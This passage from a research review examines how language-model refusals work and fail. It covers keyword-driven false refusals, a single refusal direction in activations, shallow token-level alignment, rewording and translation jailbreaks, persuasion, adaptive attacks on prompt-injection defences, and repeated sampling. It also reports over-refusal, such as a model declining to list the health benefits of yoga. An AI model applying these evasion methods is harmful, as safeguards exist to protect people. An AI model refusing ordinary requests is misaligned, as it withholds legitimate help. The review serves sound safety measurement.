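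The table is weaker evidence for the keyword explanation than it looks. Precision does not consistently fall as the vocabulary moves further from the training data. JailbreakBench is further from that data than OR-Bench, yet precision is much higher on JailbreakBench. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains. The harmful questions in XSTest have almost the same mix of these words as the harmless ones (36% safe-associated and 14% harmful-associated), yet WildGuard caught 92% of them, which it could not have done by counting keywords from these two lists.

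Tasawong and colleagues also tried to reduce the reliance on keywords without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and ran the classifier on the result. Then they subtracted part of that score from the original one:

adjusted score = original score − α × λ × score of the shuffled prompt

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on how many keywords the prompt contains. At full strength, correcting for the harmful-associated words raised average precision from 69% to 75%, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 94% to 86%. Correcting instead for the safe-associated words raised the share caught to 95% but cut precision to 65%. Alarming words are imperfect but real evidence of harm, so a classifier that ignores them loses useful information. The researchers recommend more varied training data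 instead of this correction.

Other work suggests this advice is sound. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined a related bias in classifiers that check answers. They traced it to training data in which answers with refusal wording were almost always labeled harmless, and found much less of it in classifiers trained on a wider variety of safe answers.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests, as an intuition rather than a proof, that training favours such shortcuts because superficial features like formatting and sensitive words are easier to learn than intent. On this account, once the model can handle most training examples using these features, it makes few errors, so further training does little to teach it anything deeper. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found a severe case in models trained to resist attacks while working as agents. They rejected 25–71% of harmless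 content and missed 73–86% of the attacks that did not trigger the shortcuts.

### One direction inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model with published weights. As the model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern across those numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found one direction in each model that largely controlled refusal.

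Strengthening the refusal direction in the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests. A Gemma model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests and hardly changed their other abilities. Refusal therefore seems to be a thin addition to a model that still has the harmful knowledge. This is a serious weakness in models whose weights anyone can download and modify, but users of a hosted chatbot cannot access its activations.

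The direction shows how the model represents its decision, but not what the decision depends on. A mechanism this simple can still respond to something more complex than words, just as a credit score is a single number that can depend on many facts.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks that the model cannot perform. Each kind had its own direction in the model's internal activations. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had much the same effect, with the model refusing both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, for instance whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing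 details.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two more complications, both reported in 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that families of directions in a model's activations can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful, which would be unexpected if models refused by matching words against a list.

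### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Gemma and Llama 2 models with and without safety training, and found that the training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer.

Suppose that before the cooking assistant learns to decline tax questions, it opens half its answers to them with "Sure", and 90% of those answers go on to give tax advice. Two kinds of training each cut the chance of "Sure" to 0.7%, but only the deeper kind changes what the assistant writes after "Sure".

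| Training | Chance of "Sure" | Chance of tax advice after "Sure" | Overall chance of tax advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Shallow | 0.7% | 90% | 0.63% |
| Deep | 0.7% | 10% | 0.07% |

The two trained versions would be hard to tell apart on a test with a few hundred ordinary questions. But if something gets the answer past its opening words, the shallow version, unlike the other, behaves as if it had never had the training.

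A likely reason is that an answer beginning "Sorry, I can't" nearly always continues as a refusal, so training can make whole refusals probable by adjusting only the first few tokens. That leaves little pressure to change what the model would write after "Sure".

A different training method can suppress the later tokens of an unsafe answer more strongly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured this suppression token by token. Over tokens 20 to 100, it averaged 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged one. The standard figure is well above zero, so "a few tokens deep" describes where the effect is concentrated, not a sharp boundary.

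*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's recognition of harm does not fade in the same way. When researchers read the activations at the right place, these separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as an answer grew longer. The signal was clearest when they inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn partway through the text. As with Zhao's result, the model has information about harm that it does not fully use when refusing.

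### Words and requests

The most direct test of whether refusal works like a soft word list is to change one word and leave the rest of the prompt alone. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) ran this test on eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Adding an alarming but irrelevant word to harmful prompts that the models had been answering raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing one sensitive word with a neutral synonym in harmless prompts that a model had refused cut refusals by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

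Single words therefore matter a lot, as expected if refusal works like a soft list. But then replacing the word with a synonym should also remove most refusals. On harmful prompts, it lowered the refusal rate by only 8 to 23 points, and the answers became only slightly more harmful. For a quarter of the harmful prompts, the word named the harm itself, so no synonym was free of harmful associations. In those cases, reacting to the word is the same as reacting to the meaning.

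How much a word pushes a model toward refusal appears to depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues appended each of 71,583 words to two sets of harmless prompts, one that a model tended to refuse and one that it almost always answered. For each set, they ranked the words by how far they moved the model's activations along a direction linked to refusal. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32, whereas a list that gave each word a fixed score would have produced the same ranking both times. "Bomb" was in the 97th percentile for the prompts the model tended to refuse and the 70th for those it almost always answered.

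A model may refuse a prompt with an added word because it interprets the word as part of the request, rather than because it matches words blindly. When the researchers added the ten highest-scoring words from the second ranking to prompts that the model normally answered, 99% of the resulting refusals treated the word as part of the request. If someone asks for a bread recipe and ends the message with "bomb", their intent isn't obvious, and a person might hesitate too. But when the researchers asked the same model about a stray word in a separate chat, it could usually identify the word as accidental, even though such words still affected its answers.

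Jordan's study is the best evidence that refusals depend on what a person is asking for. It collected 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. The study then rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 of the 265 cases, the model did not clearly refuse the rewritten request in any of four tries. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 cases would have had that result by chance. Rewriting inevitably changes some of the words as well as the request, and the original requests were borderline. Even so, a blocklist of alarming topics would still have blocked many of the rewritten requests.

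The experiments are consistent with models treating words as evidence about a request and giving some words too much weight. The amount of excess weight varies between models. Zhang and colleagues tested no closed models, but the commercial models' low false-refusal rates on XSTest suggest that they rely on single words less than Llama 2 did. False-refusal tests don't measure the opposite error, which is answering harmful requests. A model that has learned to help with a frozen Python process may still answer a harmful request whose wording resembles nothing in its safety training.

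## Experiments that keep the request and change the wording

A model that refuses a request because of what the answer would enable should refuse it however the user words it. Researchers can check this by rewording harmful requests that a model refuses and counting how many it still refuses. These experiments reverse the design of tests like XSTest, which keep the alarming words and change the request.

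### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested about 30 ways of rewording each of 32 harmful requests on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time. The requests were based on ones from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 when they were worded plainly, and Claude answered none. The most effective rewording got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, and a different one got Claude to answer 84%. For every request, at least one rewording worked on each model.

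They proposed two explanations. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some prompts make it impossible to do all three. Suppose a user asks the cooking assistant to estimate the cost of a dinner party in a set format that includes a line for sales tax. Leaving the line blank disobeys the instruction, and filling it in breaks the rule about tax. What the assistant does depends on which behavior its training reinforced more strongly.

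The other is mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend further than its refusals. A model learns to read from far more text, and more varied text, than it learns to refuse from. If the cooking assistant's early training included Welsh, but all its examples of declining tax questions were in English, it may understand a tax question in Welsh and answer it.

Some of the evidence for competing objectives came from small changes to the rewordings. GPT-4 answered 8 of the 32 requests when one rewording included instructions that conflicted with refusing, and none when the researchers reversed those instructions. The conflict therefore mattered, not just the oddness of the prompt.

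A comparison between models gave stronger evidence for mismatched generalisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely understood requests written in a certain encoding, and 91% of its responses were unclear. GPT-4 understood the encoding and answered about a third of the requests, so the more capable model was less safe in this test. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Ball and colleagues later made a similar argument about filters.

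Training against particular rewordings did not solve the problem either. Claude v1.3 refused all requests that involved role play, even harmless ones, but other rewordings still worked on it.

Researchers still rely on both explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for failures remain poorly understood. Wei and his co-authors could not see the companies' training data, so they could confirm the explanations only indirectly.

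### The same request in another language

Translation is the most direct test of mismatched generalisation, because a faithful translation changes every word and keeps the request. In an early test, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. For high-resource languages it stayed below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Deng and colleagues that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content, even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards.

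More recent tests find smaller gaps. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. The rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. If the true rate in English were also 9.3%, the chance of getting 75 safe answers out of 75 would be less than one in a thousand, so the gap is probably real. Its size is less certain, because a small guard classifier scored the answers and nobody checked the classifier's accuracy in those languages.

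Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report a joint test by government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other places. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, about 700 prompts in up to ten languages and had people review the answers. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. Most were slightly worse, including those in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of training text.

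Among the strongest models, the effect of language varies. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested models working as agents in seven languages and found no clear differences between languages for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. French is not a low-resource language, so the amount of training text cannot fully explain these results.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models answered safely across 18 languages. The rates were 77.5% for GPT-5.2 (compared with 92% on standard safety tests), 67% for Gemini 3 Pro (88%) and 52% for Doubao 1.8 (82%). The two sets of figures come from separate tests, so language probably accounts for only part of the difference.

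#### Safe because it did not understand

A low rate of harmful answers in some language may only mean that the model reads it badly. GPT-4o mini refused far less often in Yoruba than in English, by 46 percentage points, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026). The paper warns that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflects poor comprehension. A model that misunderstands a request may neither refuse it nor help with it. Roughly,

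harmful answers = share understood × share answered once understood

The cooking assistant shows how this can mislead. The numbers are invented.

| Tax questions | Understood | Answered once understood | Tax advice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Yoruba | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Yoruba, after better language training | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The first two rows look equally safe if a test counts only tax advice. If the company then improves the assistant's Yoruba without teaching it to refuse in Yoruba, the rate of tax advice rises fivefold. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translation alone is no longer an effective way to get past safeguards, though poor machine translation explained part of the low success rates. Better comprehension need not make a model less safe. In the Yoruba study, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English,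 Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and seldom gave harmful answers in any of them.

Refusals are also harder to count in some languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models refused harmful prompts less often in most of ten African languages than in English translation. But the measured refusal rates in the African languages were higher when the researchers used their own scoring model instead of the baseline, perhaps because theirs could read longer texts. Vij and colleagues noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a direct "no", so a scorer that looks for blunt phrases could easily miss them.

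Making a model more cautious outside English would be a poor remedy, because false refusals also vary by language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22–33% in most languages, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused the fewest.

Developers now claim that their guard classifiers cover many more languages, 119 in the case of Qwen3Guard. But developers build much of the multilingual training data by machine-translating English examples, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Such data teaches a classifier what English speakers' harmful requests look like in translation, which may differ from what Yoruba speakers write.

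### Answers that refuse and help at once

In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Telugu, the models in the government test sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions. Such answers are hard to classify when a test scores every answer as either a success or a failure.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, used four levels instead: 0 for a full refusal, 1 for a partial leak, 2 for an answer with most of the requested information, and 3 for full compliance. They took 81 harmful requests from public test sets, reworded them in up to 13 ways, and ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their weighted attack success rate is the average of

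level / 3

over all answers. Counting only full compliance, the attack success rate was 22.6%. The weighted rate was 52.7%, which breaks down as

22.6 + (2/3 × 41.7) + (1/3 × 7.0) = 52.7

where 41.7% of answers were at level 2 and 7.0% at level 1. More than half of the total comes from level 2, so the result depends heavily on how much such answers would help someone. If they were worthless, the weighted rate would be about 25%. If they were as useful as full compliance, it would be 67%.

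The study sorts safeguards into four checkpoints, according to whether they act on the prompt or the answer and whether they respond to wording or intent. Each group of rewordings targets one checkpoint. Each table cell gives the rate of full compliance, followed by the weighted rate.

| Rewordings aimed at | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
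| Wording of the prompt | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Intent of the prompt | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| Intent of the answer | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Disguising the spelling of a request worked slightly worse than asking plainly. On Gemini, the weighted rate fell from 21% to about 15%. On GPT-5, it fell by less than one point, which could be chance. A review of the answers found that models recognised the disguise as an attempt at evasion. The same tricks work well against a simple blocklist. Euphemisms worked better than plain requests on all three models, with weighted rates of 15–34%.

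Adding a legitimate-sounding purpose to a request had far more effect than any change of spelling. Claude fully complied with 3% of these requests, barely more than with plain ones, but its weighted compliance rate rose from 7% to 45%. Claude would have seemed almost unaffected if responses had been scored only as full compliance or not.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the safeguards on answers are the weakest. This is hard to establish from outside, because they used the companies' ordinary interfaces and inferred which checkpoint had failed from the kind of prompt that worked. The rewordings aimed at answers also included a legitimate-sounding purpose, so their high success rates combine the effects of the rewording and the purpose, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge.

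A bigger problem is that some rewordings changed the request. Asking how investigators recognise a fraud is different from asking how to commit one, although the answers overlap. Jordan's study found that models rarely refuse requests for an explanation, and most developers would not want them to. The scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the category of harm but not the original request, so it could not check whether an answer satisfied that request. Although it agreed with manual labels on 91% of a sample of 100 answers, the last two rows of the table probably mix real leaks with answers that a sensible developer would allow.

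The results also show that the two explanations from 2023 are hard to separate. The paper attributes partial answers to competing objectives and the effect of a legitimate-sounding purpose to mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), which reports its own support for mismatched generalisation, instead lists claims of an educational purpose under competing objectives. A model might comply because it rarely saw such claims in safety training, or because its training to be helpful outweighed its training to refuse. One test would be to add the missing examples, keep the rest of the training the same, and see whether the model then refused new requests of that kind.

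Some rewordings work without giving the model any reason to help. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) found that adding computer-optimised strings of text to the end of a request could get past several models' refusals. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti et al., 2025) found that many models answered harmful requests much more often in verse than in prose. The poetry result fits mismatched generalisation well, because verse adds no argument and safety training presumably contains few poems.

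### Persuasion with matched prompts

A better-controlled design keeps the request word for word and varies only the text around it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, used this design to test seven principles of persuasion from social psychology. For each principle, they paired prompts that used it with control prompts of similar length, tone and context that did not. The request was always for help making a regulated substance.

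The researchers tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They ran 500 conversations with each model for every combination of six substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt, or 126,000 in total. Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
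| Commitment (consistency with earlier choices) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (what others do) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The size of each increase depended a good deal on how the researchers worded the principle, so the sizes are a poor guide to which principle is strongest. The commitment prompts also added an earlier exchange to the conversation, so they changed more than the wording. Without them, the average increase falls from 16 points to about 12.

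The researchers deliberately chose substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the 35% starting point does not represent harmful requests in general. A nudge has its clearest effect on such borderline requests. Going from 35.3% to 51.3% nearly doubles the odds of compliance. If the same nudge nearly doubled the odds for the cooking assistant, its 0.7% chance of answering a tax question would rise to only about 1.3%. Persuasion of this strength therefore matters much more for borderline requests than for those a model refuses almost every time.

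*Call Me A Jerk*, a preliminary study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, had found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, where compliance rose from 33% to 72%. That model was smaller and did not reason before answering. The requests were also easier, such as asking the model to insult the user. The drop from 39 points to 16 therefore cannot be credited to better safety training alone.

Reasoning helped somewhat. The newer models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works, but suspect that models learn from human text how people respond to experts, favours and friends. If so, the same training that makes the models useful in conversation also makes them susceptible to persuasion.

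### Defences against an attacker who adapts

In most of these experiments, researchers chose their rewordings in advance, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

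Only two of the 12 defend against jailbreaks. One, RPO, adds a protective instruction that its developers tuned against known attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against the other defence, circuit breaking. The remaining ten defend against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Both kinds of defence have to handle text that an adversary can keep rewriting.

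For eight setups of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the researchers ran both a fixed prompt-injection attack and an adaptive one on the same tasks.

| Defence around GPT-5 Mini | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% |

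All eight setups, including the one with no defence, scored perfectly against the fixed attack, so that test could not distinguish the defences that helped from those that did nothing. It also could not show whether a defence's protection justified the loss in ordinary performance. With the Protect AI detector in place, the model completed only 42% of its ordinary tasks, down from 72%. The adaptive attack could use up to 800 queries per task, and typically needed between 38 and 110 when it succeeded.

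People did even better than the automated search in a competition the team held, which had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests they gave the attacker the detector's confidence scores as feedback. They tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so their success rates do not predict how often ordinary misuse succeeds. They also left out defences that set an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would inevitably fail on most of the chosen tasks. Like the access controls that Glukhov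 and colleagues proposed, those defences restrict what the agent can do. All the defences that failed depend on a model or classifier responding correctly to hostile text.

### New models and old wordings

Developers learn from published attacks, and newer models resist many of the old ones. Spelling tricks now tend to backfire, and GPT-5.1 shows no clear weakness in any of the seven languages tested. The clearest recent gain is on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, where GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 maintained high rates of harmless responses to single harmful messages and had one of the lowest false-refusal rates of any recent model.

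Progress is uneven, though. When Ma and colleagues tried established jailbreaks on models current in January 2026, the rate of safe responses was 54% for GPT-5.2, 41% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for Doubao 1.8. Publishing an attack evidently does not ensure that every developer fixes it.

Comparisons between old and new models can also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak set for GPT-6 Astra by having other models attack earlier GPT models, which it says is why the earlier models score low. Suppose two versions of the cooking assistant each answer 10% of all possible wordings of a tax question, but not the same 10%. On a test made up only of wordings that worked on the old version, the old version refuses none and the new version refuses about 90%, although it is no safer overall. If OpenAI chose its cybersecurity prompts similarly, some of the rise in refusals from 59%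 to 91.5% comes from that choice.

Even a representative benchmark measures the average failure rate over a list of wordings, which is the wrong quantity for security because an attacker needs only one wording that works. If the assistant answers one wording in a thousand, a test of 200 random wordings has an 82% chance of finding no failures. An attacker who tries 800 random wordings has a 55% chance of finding at least one, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

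Fixed tests are still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned, and a high failure rate is good evidence that a model is unsafe. A low failure rate is much weaker evidence that it is safe, especially if the test is public and developers may have trained on it. OpenAI addresses part of this problem by generating half of its fixed prompts with an attacker it did not use to produce training data.

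It also runs tests in which automated attackers adapt over several turns. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a high score on old prompts, but its strength depends on how good the attackers are. In the competition Nasr's team held, people broke scenarios that a capable automated attacker had failed to break in 800 attempts.

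## Experiments that repeat the same request many times

An attacker may not need to reword a refused request. When a chatbot samples its tokens, it can refuse a request once and answer the same request on a later try. How many tries that takes depends on the per-attempt probability, which is the chance that one attempt at one request gets a harmful answer.

### How often the answer changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, without jailbreaks, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

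The label changed more often at higher temperatures. The table shows the share of requests whose five answers at a single temperature did not all receive the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

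Many of these changes were between a refusal and partial help. Across all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did if partial help counted as a refusal. The models also did not comply more at high temperatures. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, perhaps because some answers there were incoherent.

At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer all five times. Llama did so, character for character, for 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. The likely cause is that the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. The judge was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge did not give all five the same label. At least 9 of the 81 label changes for Qwen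 2.5 at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge.

Answers from hosted commercial models also vary at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each. Repeated answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

The most unstable requests in Larsen's study were mostly for copyrighted text, which is much less dangerous than some other content a model can produce. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models complied with the copyright requests 46% of the time. Developers have probably trained their models less consistently on song lyrics than on self-harm, so the overall figure of 18–28%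 overstates how unstable the models' answers are to requests involving serious harm. Larsen did not test larger models, which may behave differently.

### Refusals at high temperature

Howard and colleagues took requests that a model refused under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at temperature 2. Across seven models, an average of 91.9% of the refusals remained refusals. But when the researchers drew ten samples per request, 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Some of these requests were harmless ones that the model had refused by mistake, so the figures are not rates of harmful answers.

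A simple classifier can predict a refusal before the answer begins. Howard and colleagues trained one on each model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The words of the refusal come later in the computation. In Qwen2.5 7B, "sorry" became the most likely next token only at layer 22 or 23 of 28.

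Sampling at a high temperature can therefore stop a model from giving a refusal it would otherwise have given. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, 43% of the samples at temperature 2 departed from the refusal produced by greedy decoding within four tokens, and about half of those did not begin like any known refusal.

The proposed remedy first has the model draft a few tokens greedily. If the draft begins as a refusal, the system completes and returns it. Otherwise, the system discards the draft and samples as usual. This raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3% and typically added 2–4% to the time other answers took. It removes much of the benefit of asking again, but it cannot help with a request that the model already answers under greedy decoding, so rewording still works.

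### The arithmetic of trying again

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. If each attempt has a small probability p of success, about 0.7/p attempts give an even chance of at least one success. This formula assumes that p stays the same, as it would if the user started a new conversation each time. If decoding is deterministic, every attempt gets the same answer, so repeating the request doesn't help.

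Tests usually report an average over many different requests, and putting that average into the formula gives the wrong result. Suppose p is 1% for every request in one test. In another, p is 2% for half the requests and zero for the rest, so the average is also 1%.

| Attempts per request | All requests at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 90 | 60% | 42% |
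| 400 | 98% | 50% |

Extra attempts add nothing for requests that never succeed, and less and less for requests that have probably succeeded already. For a given average success probability per attempt, the expected number of requests that succeed at least once is therefore highest when all requests have the same probability.

Howard's results show the same effect. If every refusal had an 8.1% chance of failing on each sample, ten samples would break 57% of them. The measured figures were much lower, at 14.5–38.2%, mainly because the failures were concentrated on a minority of requests. (Incoherent answers explain part of the gap, since they count as lost refusals in the 8.1% but not in the measured figures.)

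The average success rate can also stay the same while repeated attempts become more likely to succeed at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent each of 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models 49 times under each of 49 decoding settings. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had practically none, and a request with a small chance often succeeds at least once in 49 attempts.

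An attack's success rate over one attempt is therefore a different quantity from its success rate over many. Chouldechova and her co-authors criticise a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and an older one scored 31% with a single attempt.

Repeating a request unchanged can appear to work almost as well as a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at temperature 2, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. However, the 83% is a poor measure of danger because many of the requests were barely harmful, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

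Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 50 more clearly harmful requests, at the ordinary temperature of 0.8. None succeeded when the model answered once. When it answered each request 100 times, a judge model counted at least one success for 50% of them, while one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. The model, Llama 2, dates from 2023, and the test had no filters around it.

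### Extrapolating to thousands of attempts

Sending every request thousands of times is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from a smaller test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the per-attempt probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have a probability close to zero.

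Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests that the model has still not answered after N attempts:

unanswered share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ C × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) does not depend on N. The right-hand side is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unanswered share by the same factor, 10^(−α). The smaller α is, the more slowly the remaining requests give way. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formula implies this.)

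To use the formula, a tester sends each request n times, counts the successes and finds the α and β that fit the counts best. The combination of a beta distribution with repeated yes-or-no trials is called a beta-binomial model. The most accurate version of the forecast starts from the share that was still unanswered at the end of the test:

unanswered after N = unanswered after n × (n/N)^α

Suppose a tester asks the cooking assistant 100 different tax questions 100 times each, and it never answers 30 of them. If the fitted α is 0.4, the forecast is that 30 × 0.1^0.4, or about 12, will still be unanswered after 1,000 attempts each. A naive forecast that treats the 30 as impossible would predict that about 30 remain.

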